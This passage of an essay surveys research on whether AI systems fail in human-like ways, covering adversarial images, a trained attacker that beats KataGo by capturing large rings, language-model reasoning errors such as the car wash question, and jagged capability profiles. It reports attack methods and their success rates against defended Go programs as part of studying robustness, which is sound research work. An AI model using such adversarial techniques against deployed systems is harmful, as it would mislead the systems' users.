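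A later and more direct test suggests the opposite. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four of the best robust networks with 60 people who chose between two labels for each picture. The networks predicted an individual's choices no better than chance (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other people predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. On pictures designed to make other pairs of models disagree, the four networks did better than chance but still worse than the human majority. Networks therefore appear able to resist attacks without seeing as people do, and developers who test only for resistance could miss the difference.

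### Errors or patterns people cannot see?

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit noise, meaning accidental quirks that a network has picked up from its training pictures, as many researchers had assumed. In one version of the experiment, which Buckner describes, they altered a photograph of a dog so that a network labelled it a cat, although it still looked like a dog to people. They then relabelled it "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures altered and relabelled in this way. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on ordinary photographs it had never seen.

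The faint patterns must therefore carry information about what real cats look like, because noise would not help with new photographs. In a second experiment, the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the edited pictures were less vulnerable to attack, but also less accurate on ordinary pictures. The slogan for this finding is that adversarial examples are "features, not bugs". The finding also helps to explain why one altered picture fools many networks, since they have all learned to use the same patterns.

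Buckner argues that some of these patterns may be real properties of the world that people cannot perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see vivid contrasts in plumage that looks drab to people. Buckner suggests that a network detecting such properties could help explain the success of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. The first time it entered a prediction contest, AlphaFold beat the leading analytical models on 40 of 43 proteins.

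But a useful pattern can also be an artifact, a product of the method rather than the thing observed. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where a bright light was, but it isn't an object in the scene. Buckner proposes checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether acting on it has the expected effect. If changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably not an artifact. Adversarial examples carry over between networks, but this is only weak evidence that the patterns behind them aren't artifacts, because many networks learned from the same photographs.

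This argument matters most where nobody yet knows the right answer. In protein science, for example, a reviewer who rejected every bizarre-looking result might throw out a discovery. But a model that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it is wrong, even if it is responding to a real pattern in the stickers that people cannot see. Errors of this kind are still alien in the sense that matters for safety, because people cannot foresee when they will occur.

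### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Image networks might fail in these ways because they are not good enough. The board game Go can test that explanation, because programs play it far better than any person. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time of the research, learned by playing against itself, and one might expect that training to expose its weaknesses.

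Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first version won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early under the scoring rules. After they blocked that trick and repeated the training, the attacker learned instead to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring and capture it. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players, even though it loses to human amateurs.

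For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. The expert then won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people used the method against several other leading programs. The failure was alien in that nobody expected it from such a strong program, but once people knew about it, they could understand it and explain to novices how to avoid it.

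KataGo's developers began to train it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. It began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: later versions of KataGo with more of the same training, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a new program built with a transformer, a different network design. The table shows the results of ring attacks, including one from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. With more search steps, the program examines more possible continuations before each move.

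| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
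| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, but none of the defended programs were as robust as humans. After the nine rounds, for example, an attacker trained from an earlier starting point won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The new attacks used rings of slightly different sizes and shapes, which affected the programs far more than people. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness where it needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

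KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged whether a group was safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Since the transformer program had the same weakness, the older network design cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays against opponents like itself may rarely encounter such positions.

The contest was not quite even, because the attacker trained against a program that never learned from its losses. A human champion who lost a ring this way would watch for it in the next game, and nobody can search a human player for weaknesses as thoroughly as the attacker searched the program. The rings are still a fair comparison, because amateurs handle them correctly and a superhuman program did not. Great skill at a task therefore doesn't guarantee the simpler abilities that people assume come with it.

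These appear to be the latest published tests of Go programs, so it is unclear whether the newest versions are still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because its fixed rules and the few ways to attack should make robustness easy to achieve. They note that language models also failed badly on adversarial inputs in 2024. Some of the tricks also work on people, so not all such failures are alien.

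### From engineered failures to accidents

An aligned change to thousands of pixels is very unlikely to happen by chance. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the altered pictures fooled two networks that weren't used to make them between 57% and 89% of the time. When the researchers turned the same patterns upside down, the networks' answers changed on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. The accidental distortion from a dirty lens or a faulty sensor is much more like the upside-down pattern than like the attack.

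Other failures that researchers found by deliberate search could plausibly happen by accident. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study in which networks that labelled 70% to 80% of standard photographs correctly were tested on objects seen from unusual angles. Their accuracy fell below 20% in most cases, and even the best stayed below 50%, though people recognised the objects easily. The researchers had searched for the worst angles, but real photographs from similar angles also fooled the networks. A car's camera could photograph an overturned bus from such an angle by chance. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

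The Go case is reassuring about how rarely such failures occur, but it also shows that they can go unnoticed for years. KataGo came out in 2019 and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their research. Normal play seldom produced the dangerous positions, so the weakness did little harm but also stayed hidden. A similar record of good results would be less reassuring in fraud detection or financial trading, where opponents have a reason to look for weaknesses and repeat whatever works.

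Rare failures can also matter when nobody is trying to cause them, if people use a system often enough. Suppose one ordinary input in a million triggers a serious error. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a system that handles a million inputs a day would make the error about once a day.

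## Do language models make human kinds of reasoning mistakes?

Language models learn from human writing, so there is more reason to expect human kinds of mistakes from them than from image networks or Go programs. Further training discourages these mistakes, because developers usually reward correct answers. The resemblance to human error may therefore change as models improve.

### Believable conclusions

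People often judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Told that all students read and that some people who read write essays, many people accept that some students write essays. Far fewer accept the same argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject of the problem affects people's reasoning when only its logical form should matter.

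Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They wrote new problems that could not have been in the models' training data and gave them to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. On arguments like the one about students, both people and models were more accurate when logic and common knowledge supported the same answer. People and models also tended to get the same individual arguments wrong, more often than the believability of the conclusions could explain.

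The models resembled people less on a harder problem, the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. People usually pick the D and the 3, and even academic mathematicians solve fewer than half of such problems. People do much better with a realistic rule, such as that drinkers must be 21 or older, with cards showing drinks and ages. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules, but the large ones were generally more accurate than people, and their wrong choices followed a different pattern.

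*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that models also show content effects with other rules of logic. But the effect has almost disappeared in the best models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and plausibility agreed. The difference reached 46.9 percentage points in weak models but was under 2 points in the best ones. This measure is rough because half the arguments use invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable when they are neither believable nor unbelievable.

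### Soup on the table

Content also affects reasoning about everyday events. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on 433 short problems with two possible answers. In one problem, some soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models both do well on this. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both often answer that it gets warmer. People do better when asked to work backwards from the result. Told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they correctly infer that it was on the table.

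People were right 71% of the time. The problems fell into 11 categories, each with one set of questions about outcomes and another about causes. Across these 22 groups, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly gemma-4-12b, a small open model, favoured the right answer. For example, some problems place something north of Ali, who then turns around, which doesn't change what lies north. Both people and the model did worse when it was a painting than when it was a city.

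People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, and some wrote justifications for their answers, which suggests the errors were not just carelessness. Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether some participants might have been using chatbots, which would have made people look more like models than they are, but found no separate cluster of machine-like responses.

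The correlation of 0.89 still overstates how closely models resemble people. It comes from the best-fitting of the 46 models and compares averages over whole groups of problems. In a follow-up with scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant object, the same model's correlation was 0.40. Each problem also had only two possible answers, so a person and a model that both erred had to give the same wrong answer. The study therefore shows which problems people and models get wrong, but not whether they would make the same mistakes if they answered freely.

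Some of the "errors" may also come from reasonable readings of the question. In the follow-up, 79% of people realised that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave that answer for a stew. Perhaps they assumed that someone who turns on the stove with a stew nearby is about to heat it. If so, a model that gives the popular answer still behaves like people, but it is less clear that the two share a fault in reasoning.

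Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the cause of this similarity. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers ran a model on a problem and replaced the activity of a single head with its activity on a slightly altered problem. Some alterations changed the right answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", while others, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain", did not. The researchers classed heads as abstraction-sensitive if they affected the output more after changes that altered the right answer, and as content-sensitive if they affected it more after changes that didn't.

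They then switched off heads of each type. gemma-4-12b quickly lost its resemblance to people when they switched off its content-sensitive heads. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads did. The two types also differed in this way when results were averaged over 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match familiar patterns, and that people probably reason about everyday events in much the same way.

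The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. But switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, and these heads tend to come early in the network, so part of the lost resemblance to human errors may be due to general damage. The second half is harder to test because nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain. People can also often see such a mistake when they stop to think, so their errors may reflect performance more than competence.

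The most accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and gemma-4-12b 61%. The weaker match is partly unavoidable, since a model that rarely errs cannot share most of people's errors. But it means that human mistakes are a better guide to the mistakes of mediocre models than to those of the strongest ones, which people are more likely to trust with important work.

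### The same kinds of error on different puzzles

A better test of the kind of error has people and models construct their own answers, as they do in the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. A common wrong answer turns the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

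LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, reconstructed such wrong answers as small programs. They started with a program that applies the correct rule, then showed a language model someone's wrong answer and asked it to propose changes to a few lines of the program. They kept an altered program only if running it reproduced the wrong answer, allowing one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. In the example, changing "least common shape" to "rightmost shape" is enough to produce the wrong answer.

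They applied this method to wrong answers from 1,387 people and from two open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at high, medium and low reasoning effort. After they removed likely misclicks and copied or blank grids, the method could reproduce 49% of people's wrong answers and between 51% and 63% of the models'.

Both people and models tended to oversimplify. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for people's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method explains only part of this difference, since it shortened the programs for correct answers by just 5%. The models' wrong rules were also shorter than those in the comparison group, by 12% for Qwen and by up to 29% for GPT-OSS at low effort.

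Many wrong rules also fitted only some of the examples. This was true of about a fifth of the human errors that the method reproduced, and of between a fifth and two fifths of the models'. People and models most often went wrong by basing a rule on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. LeGris and colleagues think both settle for a rule that seems good enough.

To see whether any difference remained, they trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the changes in the programs. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people did, Qwen and GPT-OSS at high effort, the classifiers scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. For GPT-OSS at medium and low effort, they scored 0.68 to 0.77. The differences were mostly small. For example, models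 more often added needless arithmetic, and people more often left out a drawing or colouring step.

On everyday problems, the better models were less like people, but on ARC, the better models' errors were harder to tell from human ones. The two results are compatible because an accurate model can fail on few of the problems that people fail on and still make mistakes that a person might have made.

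People and models failed on largely different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, human and model success rates had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model configurations had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The second range is partly inflated because three of the four configurations are the same model at different settings. LeGris and colleagues also don't report how well two groups of people would agree, so we don't know how high a correlation to expect even among humans. Still, a correlation near 0.3 is low enough that a supervisor's own sense of which puzzles are hard would be a poor guide to which answers to check, even though the supervisor might well recognise the mistake on seeing one of these wrong answers.

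Models may do better on tasks that resemble a lot of their training data, whether or not people find those tasks easy. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 people and six older models on the plurals of invented words in four languages. The models were about as accurate as people overall, but they did better in Spanish and English than in Catalan and Greek. This fits the amount of available text better than the complexity of the grammar, though the researchers had to use the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text.

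More seriously, the puzzle study could not reconstruct about half of people's wrong answers and between 37% and 49% of the models', because they did not correspond to any small change in the correct program. The strangest errors would be among these. The method can only replace lines, not add them, so it tends to miss rules more complicated than the right one. The classifiers had only coarse information about each program and compared errors on just 56 puzzles. The most capable models now solve nearly all the puzzles in this version of ARC, so their remaining errors would have to be studied on harder puzzles.

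### Shared effects that hide different errors

Many standard psychology experiments have one condition that reliably causes more errors than another. Researchers often call a model human-like when it also does worse in the harder condition. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be weak evidence of human-likeness. The study converted 13 such experiments to text, gave them to 54 open models, and compared the results with published data from people.

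In the two-back task, letters appear one after another, and participants report a match when a letter is the same as the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier. The models resembled people in wrongly reporting matches more often for lures than for ordinary letters. But the models also reported matches for about a third of the ordinary letters, a mistake people rarely make.

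The Stroop task gives a similar result. People have to name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself, which is harder when the two conflict, as when "red" is printed in blue. In the text version, a label gives the colour. People and models both do worse when word and colour conflict, but the models' accuracy falls seven times as far. Models then answer with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

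| Measure | People | Average of 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Two-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop: accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Repeating nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |
| Falsely recognising words related to a studied list | 76.5% | 45.1% |

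The digit results are the most alien of these, because we would not expect a person who can repeat nine digits correctly to have trouble reversing three.

The text versions of the tasks explain some of the differences. The digits and letters stay in the text, so a model can copy the nine digits where a person has to remember them. This makes the two-back errors odder, because forgetting is an unlikely explanation when the letters are still available. Hou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models may fail at this task because they misunderstand the instructions. They did not test people on the text versions, and people might also make different errors without time pressure or with the letters in view.

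The choice of models also limits the results. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and 51 of the 54 models they did test answered without reasoning first. The three that reasoned were the only ones better than people at telling true matches from lures. The strongest current systems normally reason before they answer, so they may not make these errors.

Larger models are not consistently more human-like. In the nine largest models that answered directly, the excess in Stroop errors shrank to about 4 percentage points and may have been zero, but the excess of false matches in the two-back task remained at 35 points. In another task, which required responding to one colour and holding back for others, people wrongly responded on 21% of the trials where they should have held back. None of the nine models ever did, so on this task they differed from people by performing better.

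### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. This looks like a clear example of an alien error, since the question needs no special knowledge and the same systems could write working software.

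People get the question wrong surprisingly often. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post on the AI company Opper's website, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models and had another company put it to 10,000 people. Only 71.5% of the people chose driving, the correct answer. Eleven models chose driving when asked once, and only five did so in all ten repeats. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about the human rate, and GPT-5.2 was never right. Some of the 28.5% of people who answered wrong may have clicked without reading, so the true human error rate is probably lower.

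The wrong answer also has an ordinary explanation. The models' stated reasons were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. They applied a rule that usually works to a case where it doesn't, much as the bus driver in Wales followed a habit. LeGris and colleagues found the same kind of error, a choice based on the wrong feature, in both people and models. By that measure the error is fairly human, but it is alien alongside the models' other abilities, because few people who could do the rest of what these models do would get it wrong ten times out of ten.

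Some models reached the right answer through stranger reasoning than those that got it wrong. Two Perplexity models correctly chose driving, but on the grounds that producing food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten further runs, one of the two repeated this argument but chose walking every time.

Li and colleagues therefore argue that a right answer is weak evidence that a model took the car into account. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. If a model had accounted for the need to bring the car, its preference for driving should not depend on distance. But in all seven, the preference changed with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only made driving somewhat more likely at every distance. Six of the models switched to driving between 200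 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh got the original question right mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere.

They also wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. Going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, doesn't require a car. Human raters chose the action that met the requirement in 96.5% of cases where it applied and 9.8% of cases where it did not. These figures overstate human accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. Ten models, tested in July 2026, chose that action in 80% to 100% of cases where the requirement applied, but also in 12% to 39% of cases where it did not.

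The models most often erred by applying a requirement that was absent, the opposite of the car wash error. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but applied an absent one in 18% of cases. The models still made the car wash error mainly on questions of the same type, where something has to be brought along. They averaged 73% on those questions, compared with 92% to 100% on other types. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions of a question as well as the raters did.

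Harder versions of the car wash question produce far more failures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but contain figures that invite calculation, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed and kept the ones that caused failures, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The study also didn't test people, who might overlook the slotted spoon among so many figures too.

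One pattern in the results looks alien whatever the human error rate. In 44% of cases, the model GLM-5.1 pointed out that the request was impossible and then went along with it anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked four models about such cases again, either naming the problem or asking only about the fact behind it, more than 90% of the answers were right. They conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to use it. The result supports this only for cases where the first answer had already mentioned the problem, and is little evidence about cases where a model missed it completely.

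Wu and colleagues also found that two models avoided many more of the traps when told to check first whether a task is possible. But every request contains a trap, so a model that became more suspicious of everything would also score better. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, with both versions of each question. Only one of the 12 pairings of instruction and model reliably improved the model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by 4 percentage points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, raised the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 applied absent requirements by 31 percentage points.

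## Do AI systems fail where people expect difficulty?

Supervisors often decide which work to check by how hard it is. A law firm lets a trainee write routine letters alone but has a partner read an unusual contract. This approach works for an AI system with high difficulty concordance, meaning it tends to fail on tasks that people find hard. It works badly for a system with a jagged capability profile, which does some tasks very well but fails at others that people judge similar or easier.

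Difficulty concordance can be low because a system solves items that people find hard, or because it fails on items that people find easy. Both weaken the correlation between human and machine difficulty, but only the second produces errors that a supervisor who checks just the hard items would miss.

### From a jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word "jagged" and reported an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. One group used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. A second group also received a guide to using it well, and a third worked without AI. About half the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced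 better work than those without it.

The other half had to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet they received looked complete. Among the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the guide. The GPT-4 users' recommendations nevertheless scored higher for coherence.

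This experiment measured people working with GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone. The researchers designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would do poorly on it, and adjusted it over several rounds of trials. The result shows that skilled people may not notice when a familiar kind of task is beyond a model. But one problem designed this way can't show how common such tasks are.

In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves, using "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but struggled with "some very dumb problems", such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger (O'Toole, 2026, in *Phrase*). Ethan Mollick, who had worked on the consultant study, pointed to the earlier paper, and Karpathy agreed that the phrase might have come from there.

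In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI systems. For example, models did substantially worse on school maths problems when the problems included an irrelevant remark. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Researchers can test Mitchell's claim by checking how well the difficulty of items for people predicts which ones models get wrong.

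### Errors on easy tasks

In *Nature* in September 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a test of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, anagrams and questions about geography. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a summary from the team's university, Universitat Politècnica de València, the models were less accurate on tasks that people consider hard. Human difficulty was therefore some guide to where they would fail. But the models also made mistakes on the simplest tasks, so there was no "safe zone" in which users could trust them without checking.

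Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that the mismatch might shrink over time. Zhou and colleagues found that it had grown, because newer models had improved mainly on hard tasks rather than easy ones.

The newer models also avoided fewer questions. They gave more right answers, but a growing share of their other responses were wrong answers rather than avoidance, according to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*. Unlike people, the models did not tend to avoid answering more often as questions got harder. Careful wording did not reliably prevent errors either, since a prompt that worked well on hard tasks could still produce wrong answers on simple ones.

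Human checkers did not make up for these faults. They could tell which tasks were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them, even though they were allowed to say they weren't sure.

These results describe models from 2023 and earlier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), outside experts point out that the human participants were not specialists, and that anagrams and sums are unusually hard for language models and not what most people use them for. One of them, Pablo Haya Coll, tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. According to Universitat Politècnica de València, the problems persisted in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both reports can be true, since a model can make far fewer mistakes and still make some on easy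 tasks.

### Exams and word puzzles

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared 21 models with students on 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. Trials with students had established how hard each question was.

The researchers first asked the models to estimate how hard each question would be for students. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results, and different models' estimates matched each other better than they matched those results. More capable models were not reliably better at this. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44.

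These estimates show how well models judge how hard questions are for people, but not which questions the models themselves get wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also treated the 21 models as a group of test-takers and used their own answers to work out how hard each question was for models.

| Exam | Correlation between student and model difficulty | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
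|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low largely because the models solved many questions that students found hard. Easy questions that most of the models got wrong were very rare. Someone who checked only the hard questions would waste a lot of effort on correct answers but miss few of the errors that most models share. A single model could have made its own mistakes on easy questions, though, and this check would miss them.

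Exam scores may also overstate the models' abilities. Mitchell points out that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This suggests it had seen many of the earlier problems in training.

Word puzzles give clearer examples of failure on easy items. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five small Qwen3 models, in a total of 39 configurations, on 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word has to contain one particular letter. The researchers also had results from 10,000 players per puzzle.

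The models tended to miss the words that people missed, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.42, but nearly all of them also missed some very easy words. On average, 91% of players found "data", while 94% of the configurations missed it. The results for "papa" and "toon" were similar. Thirty of the configurations were small Qwen models, but even if those missed "data" every time, the Claude and GPT configurations must have missed it in at least 7 out of 10 attempts.

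The comparison was not quite equal, because players could use hints such as a table of the remaining words by first letter and length. Leaving out a word is also a milder failure than giving a wrong answer. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models rely on common letter sequences and so miss words with unusual ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

AI results matched human difficulty more closely on a Dutch test. For *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors wrote puzzles with three clues that share one answer. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three people attempted each of 200 puzzles, and 54% of their answers were right. The table shows how two models did on the puzzles, grouped by how difficult people found them.

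| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Both models did better on the puzzles that more people solved, and most of the other models followed roughly the same trend. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved most of the puzzles that all three people missed. Van Noord and Voors looked through these puzzles but found no single reason for its success. The model still failed on nearly 5% of the puzzles that everyone solved.

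GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers were mostly ones a person might give. Of the 28 responses first marked wrong in one run, 16 fitted one or two of the puzzle's three clues, and none was unrelated to them. Fietje 2, a small Dutch model, repeated part of a clue or gave an unrelated answer in 62 of 188 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol differed most clearly from people in the puzzles it left blank. One person left 47 unanswered for lack of a good enough idea, while GPT-5.6 Sol left seven, all because it reached its output limit before settling on an answer.

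### Why ability might be uneven

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) traces the jaggedness of AI abilities to uneven training data. Text and images record what people did, but seldom how they noticed a mistake, changed their approach or worked out what someone else was feeling. On this view, models perform well on abilities that are common in the data and unreliably on those that are rare. Developers may not notice, because standard tests mostly leave out the rare abilities too.

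Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess endgames in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with movable pieces, but they often filled the app with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled with the movable pieces, but would have made sure that the app worked. They call this error "alien", and it fits the definition used here.

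The training-data explanation is plausible. McCoy, Yao and colleagues had already argued in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that understanding these systems requires considering the problem they were trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. But the explanation is hard to use for prediction. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell notes that outsiders don't know what a model's training data contained. It is also unclear what would count as unfamiliar to a model trained on nearly everything in a field such as mathematics. If researchers discover where the data was sparse only after a model fails, they can explain any failure this way without being able to predict one.

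Models may also learn only part of what their data could teach them. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this in small networks, using a task with a known right answer for every input. The network sees a series of boards, each with five slots of numbers. Only the total in the first slot matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch's position sets the odds for the next board, which the network has to predict.

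Once the network was trained, Tsiokos tried to read the five totals from its internal activity with a simple classifier. The classifier recovered the first total 97% to 98% of the time, but the other four only 5% to 10%. The network had learned to add up only where the task required it. Even in the first slot, its mistakes clustered near the boundaries between low, medium and high.

The network's average error on ordinary boards was tiny, but on specially constructed sequences its worst predictions were about as wrong as they would be with the switch in the opposite position. A person who predicted the boards this well would almost certainly be able to add up the other slots too, so the gap would surprise a supervisor. Partial learning does not fully explain the failures, because some remained when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals. The networks were tiny, and the study did not test whether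 larger systems fail in the same way.

### How a good average can hide weak spots

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to show why a system with good average results can still let its users down. Imagine a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The pillars are tasks the AI system can do correctly, and a longer span between them means a greater risk of error. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is:

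0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the system knows the answers at random points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. If a task lies at distance a from the nearest known answer on one side and distance b on the other, its expected squared error is:

ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known answer and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. The average gap between known answers is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the average gap around a task is 2/λ. The mean error within a gap is a sixth of the gap's length, so users face an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the mean error in a gap of average length.

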